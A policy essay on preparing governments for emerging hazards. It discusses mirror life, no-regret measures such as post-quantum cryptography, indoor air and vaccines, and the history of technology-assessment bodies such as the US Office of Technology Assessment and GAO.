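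A government can instead prepare for a class of harm, defined by what a hazard does. Four properties of hazards are especially useful for defining these classes because each makes ineffective a response that governments normally rely on.

| Property of the hazard | Response that stops working | What a government can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| It spreads by itself | Recalling or cleaning it up after release | Approval before the experiment, and early detection |
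| It persists in the environment | Waiting for the harm to fade | Baseline measurements, and a rule on who pays for removal |
| It is cheap to copy | Controlling the original developer | Rules on publication, and controls on any scarce input |
| It is hard to attribute | Deterring people by threatening punishment | Record-keeping by suppliers, and forensic laboratories |

Biologists already have a practical reason to work this way. Existing oversight often depends on whether an experiment uses a particular organism or genetic sequence. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, points out that this approach is hard to apply to synthetic cells, which range from mixtures of biochemicals that cannot reproduce to entities with their own genome. She argues that oversight should depend on a system's properties, intended use and setting.

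A class of harm has the drawback of unclear boundaries. A researcher can check a list of organisms in a minute, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether something could persist in soil. A rule against everything that might spread would also prohibit a lot of ordinary microbiology. A class of harm is therefore more useful for deciding who must ask for a review than for deciding what to ban.

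The most general option is to have the staff, money, laboratories, legal powers and practised procedures to respond to anything, which requires no forecast of which technologies will come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse find improvements in general decision-making especially promising because they help with many challenges at once, including ones nobody has thought of. But general capacity does not itself prohibit any laboratory from doing anything, and it helps only if there is still time to act after someone notices the problem.

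### Mirror life, a hazard named decades early

Mirror life is the best current example of preparing for a named technology. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems. Nobody has made one, but scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years, according to an estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND.

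Scientists first warned in 1992 against trying to create mirror life, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation nevertheless awarded nearly $4 million to two universities to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Public bodies in China and the European Union also funded early work in the field. People had identified the hazard correctly, or at least plausibly, but for 27 years nobody turned the warning into a condition on grants.

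In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a long technical report. Several of the leading scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria had once tried to make them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to slides from a later National Academies workshop, the 38 researchers proposed as a starting point that nobody should create mirror bacteria, given what is now known, but that work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. They also wanted scientists to study the risks openly without moving closer to making the organism, and governments to consider how to handle the technologies that lead up to it.

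Scientific bodies responded quickly by their usual standards. A conference at Asilomar in early 2025 declared that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks" (quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). In June, scientists and ethicists meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris also concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, called for clear red lines and suggested a dedicated global forum.

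Binding rules have come more slowly. Britain's main research funder simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. As of July 2026, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on selling long stretches of mirror DNA were still proposals. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that the 2024 warning had not led to an immediate moratorium.

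Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that waiting for clearer evidence would be a mistake, because the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They see few reliable early warning signs, so a rule that tightens as evidence arrives would give little protection. They want the United States to commit clearly to not making mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to start now on treaties and legislation because these take a long time.

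### Objections to the mirror life campaign

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should still work. He expects mirror bacteria to be far less dangerous than drug-resistant pathogens. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of the workshop mentioned above, lists similar doubts. Attendees' views on the threat varied. One noted that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking, and another thought it premature to identify ways of reducing the risk.

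Even if Perrin is right, banning mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, because they seem to have few uses. Sebastian Oehm, whose company explores mirror proteins, says that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. This makes mirror life, like blinding lasers, an unusually easy case for an advance rule.

The disagreement is harder to set aside for earlier stages of the research. Many experts regard a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell, as the milestone to watch. Fady would prefer that nobody make one. Others say it would make useful mirror molecules easier to manufacture and would still be far from a living cell. Oehm wants a limit set well short of the final danger, so that a small breach would not reach it. But an earlier limit stops more useful research, so it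 matters more whether the danger is real.

Alta Charo, a legal scholar at the University of Wisconsin, told the workshop how earlier rules had gone wrong at this point. Bans on human cloning in the 1990s often covered laboratory work unrelated to making babies. American restrictions on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often included embryos because of a careless definition. Charo regards a pause with no criteria for ending as a prohibition, and criticised the 2015 summit on gene editing because its organisers advised a moratorium until there was "societal consensus" but never said what would count as one.

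The gene-editing episode also shows the risk of naming hazards early. In 2016 a US threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later editions moved it to a list of technologies to watch and eventually dropped it. The intelligence analysts correctly identified an important technology but overstated what it meant for security. None of the forecasting scores above would capture that error.

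There is also an argument about who raised the alarm. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate held by a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, notes that mainstream public funders supported the early research, while philanthropies linked to existential-risk networks have supported much of the campaign against it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the National Academies workshop, draws its advisory committee from people who wrote the 2024 warning. These ties are a good reason to seek checks by people outside the campaign, so the German committee's review counts for more than another joint statement would.

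At the same debate, Adam Day of the UN University said that "the problem isn't anticipation — it's policy lag", and gave climate change as an example. The history of mirror life mostly supports this. The name existed in 1992, but no group of respected people made a concrete request until 2024. However, mirror life is a simple idea that a biologist can describe long before anyone can carry it out, and many other hazards will be harder to describe in advance.

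### What to leave for later

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a test for deciding what to prepare now, in reply to a sceptic who would leave almost everything until AI is good enough to do the work. They accept that waiting is sometimes sensible. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until it arrives. Similarly, a committee that spends two years drafting rules for a distant hazard may be doing work that AI could later do better and much faster.

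MacAskill and Moorhouse see three main reasons to start preparing anyway. First, a challenge may arrive before AI can help with it, as could happen with new weapons. Second, an opportunity may close. International norms on autonomous weapons are taking shape now, and the two expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, which might last as long as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has. Third, preparation may take years because people need training and states need to negotiate.

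Another opportunity closes when it becomes clear who will get a technology first. Until then, governments may agree to share the gains, because a guaranteed 20% is worth more to most of them than a 20% chance of everything. Once one government has won, it has no reason to sign. The balloon ban of 1899 is a good example of such an agreement, but the Moon Agreement is a poor one because in 1979 the states that refused to join already had a fair idea of who would be able to mine the Moon.

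Their example of something that can mostly wait is nanotechnology, in particular machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely. They expect it to come late in the period of rapid progress, when much better AI advice should be available, so they see limited value in preparing now. They still want a few people to develop expertise in it.

The idea that later AI will handle preparation better is strongest for drafting and analysis, and much weaker for anything that needs a parliament to vote, a laboratory to open or two rival states to trust each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that officials may be unable to use the best AI because of procurement and privacy rules, or may ignore advice they dislike. Governments would have to fix those problems early to rely on AI later.

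One weakness of the test is that it relies on forecasts of timing, which forecasters do badly. A rough forecast is enough, since each hazard only has to be placed before or after the arrival of AI able to help. But nanotechnology shows how a mistake could matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse list mirror bacteria among the things nanotechnology might make, and they describe synthetic biology as one possible route to it. If nanotechnology came early, it could bring one of the urgent hazards with it.

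### Sorting a list of hazards

A government could combine this test with the choice between names, classes and general capacity. For each hazard on its list, it would go through five steps:

1. Imagine that the hazard appears tomorrow. If the authorities could not keep the damage to a level that society can recover from, prevention has to be in place beforehand.
2. Estimate the slack: the years until the earliest credible arrival at today's pace, divided by a plausible speed-up, minus the years that the slowest necessary measure takes. If the result is small or negative, start now.
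3. If there is plenty of slack, check whether some opportunity will close sooner, and start on that part.
4. Look for an act that people can recognise and that few have a good reason to perform. If there is one, write a rule that names it. Otherwise, prepare for the class of harm.
5. Defer whatever is left, keep a few experts on it, and set a date to look again.

If the 2024 warning about mirror life is right, the damage could not be contained, so prevention has to come first. The earliest credible arrival is ten years away. The ban on blinding lasers took nine years from the first proposal, so a similar treaty would be ready with one year to spare at today's pace. If AI only doubled the speed of the laboratory work, the treaty would come four years too late, and at ten times the speed it would come eight years too late. Governments should therefore begin negotiating now and use conditions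 on research grants in the meantime, because these are quicker to adopt. Creating a mirror bacterium is specific enough for a rule to prohibit. The mirror ribosome is a more doubtful target, and a grant condition also suits it better because a funder can change the condition when new evidence comes in.

A mathematical break in widely used encryption would do some irreversible damage, because an eavesdropper who has stored old messages could then read them. There is also no spare time to prepare, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already found weaknesses of this kind. But banning a named act would not work well, because nobody can say beforehand which algorithm will fail, and defenders need the same mathematics as attackers. A method of attack is easy to copy once it is public, which points towards confidential reporting and systems whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly. Neither requires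 knowing which algorithm will fail next.

Large-scale asteroid mining would have plenty of slack on most estimates, and better AI advice might well arrive first. Under the third step, though, some of the work should start now. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever took space resources first could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, and states can bargain over this more easily before they know who will lead. A government should work on the principles while any new space agreement is still open, and leave the detailed mining code until later, given what happened to the seabed code of 1982.

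Machines that place molecules precisely are the best candidate for deferral. They could do irreversible harm, which is a reason for caution under the first step, but they seem distant and nobody has identified an opportunity that is about to close. There is also no obvious act to forbid yet, because the same machine might make medicines. For now, it would be enough to have a few experts follow the subject and to set a date for reviewing it. If the machines arrive sooner than expected, rules written for anything that spreads by itself would cover some of the worst uses.

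The procedure does not help with hazards that are missing from the list. If most hazards are missing, a government should fund general capacity before it prepares for the less likely hazards on the list.

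## Measures worth taking whichever hazard comes first

A government that cannot tell which hazard will arrive first can look for no-regret measures, whose benefits exceed their costs whichever of the hazards considered comes first. Officials often use the term more loosely, for anything that seems good value on average. But a measure can do very well on average because it would be hugely valuable in one case and useless in the others, so a government that adopts it is still relying on a forecast of which hazard will come first.

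### Three ways to spend the same money

Suppose the first hazard will be a pathogen, a chemical or a cyberattack, and a government can afford only one of three measures. Each measure costs 1 unit, which might be a billion dollars. The table shows the losses each would avert.

| Measure | Pathogen | Chemical | Cyberattack | Average gain after cost, at equal odds | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
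| Vaccine plant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Respirators | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Emergency reserve | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Regret here is how much worse off the government is than if it had bought the best measure for the hazard that came. If a pathogen comes, the vaccine plant has a net benefit of 9 and the reserve has a net benefit of 3, so a government that chose the reserve has a regret of 6.

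The reserve has the highest expected value at equal odds, and it is the only one of the three measures that pays for itself in every case. That makes it the only no-regret measure, but the name is misleading because it means only that the government will never wish it had kept the money. The government could still wish it had bought a different measure, and the reserve has the largest possible regret of the three. A minister who wanted to keep the worst regret as small as possible would buy respirators.

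The best choice also depends on the odds. The vaccine plant's expected benefit is ten times the probability of a pathogen, while the reserve's is always 4, so the plant is better once that probability passes 40%. If a pathogen and a chemical are equally likely, respirators are better than the reserve when the chance of a cyberattack is below about 27%. A moderately good forecast can therefore justify a specific defence, but forecasters tend to be overconfident, which is a reason to want a probability more than slightly above the threshold.

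Bundling measures can hide a weak one. All three together cost 3 and avert losses of 20, 9 or 4, depending on the hazard. The package therefore averts more than it costs in every case, even though the vaccine plant and the respirators add nothing against a cyberattack. A finance ministry should ask how much each measure adds to the others.

The example also assumes that one of the hazards arrives and that only the first one matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect hard decisions to come in rapid succession, in which case a measure that still works after its first use may pay off again. If no hazard arrives, all three measures lose money. A measure can then recover its cost only if it's also useful in ordinary years.

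### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

The closest thing to a no-regret measure in this field began as a defence against a different hazard, quantum computers. Most secure connections rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, or check a signature, without sharing a secret beforehand. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that takes too long to solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and newer systems use a problem about elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve both quickly.

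In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements and to try to break one another's proposals. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a page it has kept up to date, lists six conferences on the work between April 2018 and September 2025. NIST issued its first standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

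AI found weaknesses in existing cryptography before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break it. Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The new standards do not share them because they rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they moved the date to the first half of 2027.

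Governments had already started to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. An executive order earlier in 2026 had brought the deadline for US federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up again. Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency also wanted organisations with sensitive data to move faster, but recommended a measured approach for most users.

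None of the official statements named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's list of methods to look for that the very widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a weaker conclusion from the same list, because earlier NSA guidance had already left those curves out. Hurst adds that nobody has to settle the question to know what to do. Operators can start replacing the old algorithms while experts disagree about which one has failed, which is a large part of the appeal of a no-regret measure.

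The security writer Bruce Schneier raised the serious objection that AI might find the new algorithms easier to break than the old ones, because cryptographers have studied them for much less time (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and said it remained confident in its standards, but it was unlikely to express doubts about its own standards so quickly.

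Better evidence on the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA comes from an attempt to attack them. In November, Anthropic shared new results on lattices with outside cryptographers, who reviewed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026). The main result is a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind both standards. It shows that if designers enlarged the lattices in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than they had believed. Against the current standards, the attack is far less effective than older ones, and breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

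The standards survived, but the reviewers expect the attack to improve, and Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Otto's early report also presented these lattice results as the reason for the NSA's advisory, but the companies later clarified that the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to these results.

### HAWK and the case for variety

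HAWK, a signature scheme that its designers withdrew in July 2026, was meant to add the variety that NIST had requested in 2022. It relied on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways, a problem that no standard used. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the AI model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

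Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the team had deliberately pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far", according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached similar results later that week. Longer keys could still make HAWK secure, but it would then be too slow to compete. Researchers found they could completely break an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

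HAWK and SIKE suggest that it is sensible to delay adoption for the years it takes experts to try to break every entry in a public contest. If banks had installed either scheme as soon as it appeared, they would have had to remove it in a hurry.

The delay after 2024 is harder to defend. The contest had finished by then, but two of the world's leading AI companies still expected to take several more years to switch. A standard offers no protection until people install it. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so each year of delay adds to what they may eventually read. Some military equipment stays in service for decades.

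A hybrid partly avoids the choice between old and new systems by combining keys from two different ones, so an attacker has to break both. Valsorda, whom Schneier quotes, points out that the NSA now accepts a common hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, contrary to its earlier recommendations. But if the curve is one of the weakened ones, the hybrid's security may depend mostly on ML-KEM. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore recommends hybrids built on different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise more varied systems even if they are less efficient.

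Post-quantum cryptography fails the strict test, because it would be a poor investment if lattice-based cryptography were the next thing to break. The ability to replace any algorithm quickly comes closer to passing. For that, an operator needs a list of where its systems use cryptography, software that can accept a new algorithm, and a plan for machines that nobody can update. This helps whichever algorithm fails, and it also makes ordinary security repairs easier. It does nothing about a pathogen, so it's a no-regret measure only for threats to encryption.

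### Cleaner air and better masks

Cleaner indoor air is the most promising candidate among biological measures because ventilation and filters work even when nobody has identified the pathogen. MacNaughton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that doubling ventilation in American offices would cost less than $40 per person a year and raise productivity by about $6,500. The second figure is very large, and they extrapolated it from cognitive tests. But even 1% of that gain would exceed the cost, so better office ventilation could plausibly pay for itself without a pandemic.

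Ultraviolet light can also disinfect air. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals caught the infection from untreated air, but fewer than 10% did when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. Those lamps shone above people's heads because conventional germicidal light can hurt skin and eyes. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength that barely gets through the outer layer of skin, so lamps can shine into occupied space. In a room-sized chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) used five far-UVC lamps to cut live airborne bacteria by 98%, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour.

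Lamps that kill bacteria in a chamber may not keep people well. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps (not specifically far-UVC) in four South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lamps were only in shared areas, and residents may have infected one another elsewhere. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. A government has good reason to pay for large trials now, but not yet to install far-UVC lamps in every public building.

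Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, work against almost any particle, but the trial evidence for them is weaker than the physics suggests. Radonovich and colleagues (2019) compared respirators with ordinary medical masks among American health workers and found no significant difference in influenza. In a season, 8.2% of the respirator group caught it, against 7.2% of the medical-mask group. The workers wore them only near patients, so the trial provides little evidence about wearing a respirator all day during a severe outbreak.

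Disposable respirators usually have a shelf life of about five years. If a key worker would need 100 of them at 50 cents each, replacing that supply every five years costs $10 a year per worker. A reusable rubber respirator that costs $30 and lasts ten years comes to $3 a year, before spare filters. With the right cartridge, it also protects against some toxic gases, so it is one of the few items useful against both a pathogen and a chemical.

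### Looking for pathogens in sewage

Testing wastewater can reveal an infection before doctors see any patients. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London sewage and offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine, although nobody had become paralysed. But they already knew what to test for, whereas metagenomic monitoring reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could in principle find a new pathogen.

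Detecting a new virus in sewage takes a lot of sequencing because most of the genetic material comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in ten million comes from the virus, reading a million fragments will probably miss it, while reading a billion should find about a hundred. Analysts then have to recognise those fragments as dangerous, which is easier if the virus resembles a known one or carries signs of engineering.

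Early detection also has no value unless someone acts on it. If a monitoring network provides three weeks of extra warning but the health ministry takes three weeks to arrange a meeting, the warning prevents no harm. Monitoring is therefore a good investment only when paired with a rehearsed response.

### Vaccines prepared before the virus

About 25 families of virus infect people. In prototype-pathogen research, scientists study one or two members of each family so that they can adapt a vaccine quickly when a relative appears. The best evidence for this approach comes from work on coronaviruses. While studying MERS, a coronavirus identified in 2012, researchers had learned to alter the virus's spike protein so that it stays in the shape that produces the most useful antibodies. After Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID virus in January 2020, researchers made the same change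 to its spike protein, and a volunteer received the first trial dose about nine weeks after the release.

Gouglas and colleagues (2018) estimated that taking at least one vaccine through early human trials for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion. That is much less than a pandemic costs, but it doesn't cover factories or large trials. If an outbreak came from a neglected virus family, most of the vaccine work would still have to be done.

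Europe tried to prepare both pandemic flu vaccines and their approval in advance. Under its "mock-up" procedure, a company submitted a complete file on a vaccine made with a strain such as H5N1 bird flu. If a pandemic came, the company would substitute the new strain and regulators would review only the changes. The World Health Organization declared a flu pandemic on June 11, 2009, and the European Commission authorised the first two vaccines based on these files on September 29.

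Europe's approval was quick, but the United States had approved its vaccines two weeks earlier by treating them as a change of strain in an ordinary seasonal vaccine. The European files were most useful for vaccines with an adjuvant, because these had no seasonal licence to build on. An adjuvant is an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, so each dose needs less of the scarce material. Making the vaccine took months in both places, and advance paperwork could not shorten that.

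Pandemrix, one of the European vaccines, later turned out to raise the risk of narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder. Finnish researchers estimated about one extra case for every 16,000 children and teenagers vaccinated. A trial of a few thousand people could not have detected this, whenever it took place. Advance approval therefore needs close monitoring of side effects once millions of people receive the product, and an agreed way to compensate those it harms.

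### Which measures pass

Mirror bacteria are a useful test of general defences because some would work against their reversed molecules and others would not. Filters stop particles of a given size whatever their chemistry, and ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA as it does ordinary DNA. But the enzymes used in standard sequencing cannot copy mirror DNA, so metagenomic monitoring that relies on them would miss it.

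| Measure | New airborne virus | Mirror bacterium | Toxic chemical | No disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better ventilation and filters | Helps | Helps indoors | Depends on the source and filter | Probably pays |
| Reusable respirators | Helps | Helps | Helps with the right cartridge | Minor uses |
| Metagenomic monitoring | Helps if someone acts | Misses it | No help | Tracks ordinary disease |
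| Prototype vaccines | Helps within studied families | Doubtful | No help | Some medical knowledge |
| Mock-up vaccine files | Mainly influenza | No help | No help | Little |

None of these measures would help much if encryption failed. Ventilation comes closest to passing the strict test, because of its everyday benefits. The others are good bets that the first hazard will be biological. A government need not reject them for that reason, but it should compare them with defences against specific hazards rather than automatically approving them as "no-regret".

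Upkeep can also change the result. If the emergency reserve in the worked example cost 0.2 a year to maintain, its total cost would reach 4 after 15 years and it would no longer be worthwhile. Governments often avoid upkeep costs by quietly letting preparations decay. The US gave out about 85 million respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had replaced few of them by 2020. The White House proposed cutting spending on American wastewater monitoring from about $125 million a year to about $25 million for 2026.

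Even a full stockpile may create false confidence, because counting doses doesn't show how well they work. Britain spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu and wrote off £74 million of it, largely because poor records left officials unsure whether hospitals had stored it properly. A 2014 Cochrane review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

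General measures also compete with specific ones, sometimes for people and attention rather than money. A treaty against mirror bacteria would cost little compared with ventilating every school, but it needs diplomats, biologists and a minister's attention. If ministers assume that clean air has dealt with biological threats, they may never start negotiating the treaty. It would still be necessary, because filters cannot protect soil or crops from an organism that spreads outdoors.

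## Setting up a standing capacity to assess new technologies

Air filters work even when nobody knows what is in the air, but bans and treaties require someone to first recognise the hazard and explain it to people who can act. For mirror life, this happened only 32 years after the first warning, when researchers did it on their own initiative. A government that wants this done reliably needs staff assigned to do it.

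### The work of an assessment body

Technology assessment usually goes through five steps:

1. Staff scan research for developments that may call for a public decision.
2. They select a few to study, usually together with the politicians who will use the results.
3. They study each one by reading the research and questioning scientists, companies and critics.
4. They set out options, with the likely costs and side effects of each.
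5. They follow up to see what the government did and whether the facts have changed.

Heilprin (2026), in *AI in 2026*, describes a scan by the Geneva foundation GESDA that draws on 2,390 researchers from 89 countries and looks 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Following up on recommendations mostly takes persistence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks what happens to its recommendations. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that its science team had made 210 recommendations in audits since 2019, of which agencies had agreed with 194 and carried out 94.

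Someone drafting a rule needs indicators, thresholds and a list of legal gaps, and will get little use from a general essay on a technology's promise and dangers. Indicators are quantities monitored because they show how near a hazard is, and thresholds are the values at which the danger changes. For mirror bacteria, one indicator could be how many of a ribosome's fifty-odd proteins chemists have made in mirror form, and a working mirror ribosome could be a threshold. The list of gaps would show which laboratories are not bound by any funder's conditions and whether companies selling long strands of mirror DNA have to check who is buying.

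### The Office of Technology Assessment

The best-known assessment body was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Legislators created it in 1972, when they were voting on missile defences, supersonic aircraft and energy projects using figures from an executive branch they no longer trusted, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that OTA's budget was $2 million in 1974, its first year of funding, and $21.3 million in 1995, its last full one. By then OTA could employ up to 143 permanent staff, and it consulted about 2,000 outside experts a year. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

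A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office. A committee chair could ask for a study, and the board decided whether to approve it. A small team then worked with an advisory panel that included people with opposing interests, and sent its draft to outside reviewers. The finished report normally offered Congress several options rather than one recommendation.

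The even split between parties did not make OTA neutral at first. Board members placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 a Republican member resigned, complaining that the chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had turned the board into a "one-man operation". Russell Peterson, the next director, insisted on controlling who worked there. He later recalled that when a senator threatened to halve the budget, he replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. Peterson won control of staffing, and OTA's reputation improved.

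OTA's influence is hard to measure. In 1983 it reviewed the evidence on polygraphs and found no scientific basis for using them to screen staff. Five years later Congress strictly limited their use by employers. But few OTA reports led so clearly to a law. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, political scientist Bruce Bimber concluded that OTA did not visibly swing votes and mostly helped committees frame issues. Sometimes its advice persuaded Congress to do nothing, which left no law as evidence of its influence. Other reports became useful years later. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress sought out OTA's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction.

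Five staff members of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed 18 of its reports for *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). They found lapses of objectivity in seven reports, and little or no analysis of the options in about eight. Options usually came from brainstorming and from the project director "sitting and thinking". Reports that began from an existing problem had better policy analysis than the five that began from a new technology. The reviewers suggested that current problems may be easier to understand than future ones. Five reports is a small sample, but the result suggests that an assessment body may struggle to write precise rules for technologies that do not exist yet.

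### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own budget before making deeper cuts elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) accounted for less than 1% of that budget, but Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, argue that closing it appealed to Republicans mainly because eliminating a whole agency was symbolic. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Congress that OTA should be abolished even though it did good and useful work.

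Many Republicans had also never forgiven OTA for a 1984 paper that said President Reagan's planned missile shield had very little chance of working. A single contractor wrote the paper, without the usual advisory panel. Critics complained, with some reason, that OTA's reports arrived after Congress had already decided. Few members defended the office, because only committee chairs could request studies and most other members had little to do with it. OTA closed in September 1995.

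Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, repeatedly proposed this (Duffany, 2026). In 2019 the House voted for $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

### The audit office takes over

GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002, with a study of biometric checks at borders. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science team, which grew from 49 people to a projected 175 in 2025. Between 2019 and February 2025 the team published 32 full assessments and 53 two-page summaries, which typically took three months each. It also answers questions from members of Congress, sometimes within 24 hours, and did so more than 90 times in 2024. This is an improvement on OTA, which had no good way to help a committee that needed an answer within a month.

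GAO's long-range scanning is more limited than its assessment work. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists published and continuing assessments that include vaccine development, engineered microbes and the attribution of chemical weapons. But GAO's first two papers on long-range trends, the second of which came out in April 2026, covered only three technologies each. Requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95% of GAO's resources, which leaves little for hazards Congress hasn't asked about. Graves and Schuman would let GAO do most of the work and add a small new office for long-range scanning.

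Being part of a large agency gives the team some protection. According to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, by the advocacy group CSRL, proposed cuts endangered about 2,200 jobs at GAO and could have ended technology assessment there. Congress kept GAO's funding flat instead. But costs have risen, and even the increase GAO requested for 2027 would leave its workforce about 10% smaller than in late 2024.

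### Experts in Germany, citizens in Denmark

Germany's parliament has had an assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a contract that comes up for renewal every five years. Members from each parliamentary group choose topics by consensus, which makes it hard for a majority to use the office against its opponents but also lets any group keep an awkward subject off the list. The office's best-known study, published in 2011, examined the effects of a long power cut, whatever its cause, and found that essential supplies would begin to fail within days. A study like this remains useful even if nobody anticipated the hazard that causes the disruption.

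The Danish Board of Technology instead asked what the public would accept. In its consensus conferences, about fifteen people with no special knowledge of a technology spent two weekends learning about it, questioned experts in public for several days and then wrote recommendations. The first conference, in 1987, was on gene technology in industry and farming. Denmark's parliament followed the panel's advice to keep animal projects out of a research programme.

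A panel of fifteen people can say whether they would give up a possible medicine to avoid a small chance of disaster, and experts have no special authority on that question. Its members cannot represent a country or tell whether a mirror bacterium would survive in soil. Such a panel would suit the dispute over the mirror ribosome better than the ban on mirror bacteria, because banning the bacteria gives up little.

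Denmark's government stopped funding the board in 2011, and its staff carried on as a private foundation. The two most admired bodies of this kind, in Washington and Copenhagen, both lost their public funding in ordinary budget rounds.

| Body | Who chooses topics | Who does the work | Usual time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Committee chairs and a bipartisan board | Own staff, with outside panels | 18 to 24 months | Closed in 1995 |
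| GAO's science team | Mostly Congress | Own staff | 3 months for a summary, much longer for an assessment | Grew from 2019, now short of money |
| German office | All parliamentary groups, by consensus | Contracted institute | One to two years | Still operating |
| Danish board | The board | Lay panels, with experts as witnesses | Several months | Lost public funding in 2011 |

### Anticipatory governance in the laboratory

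David Guston had a chance to try out all three parts of anticipatory governance as director of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which the US National Science Foundation funded from 2005 to 2016.

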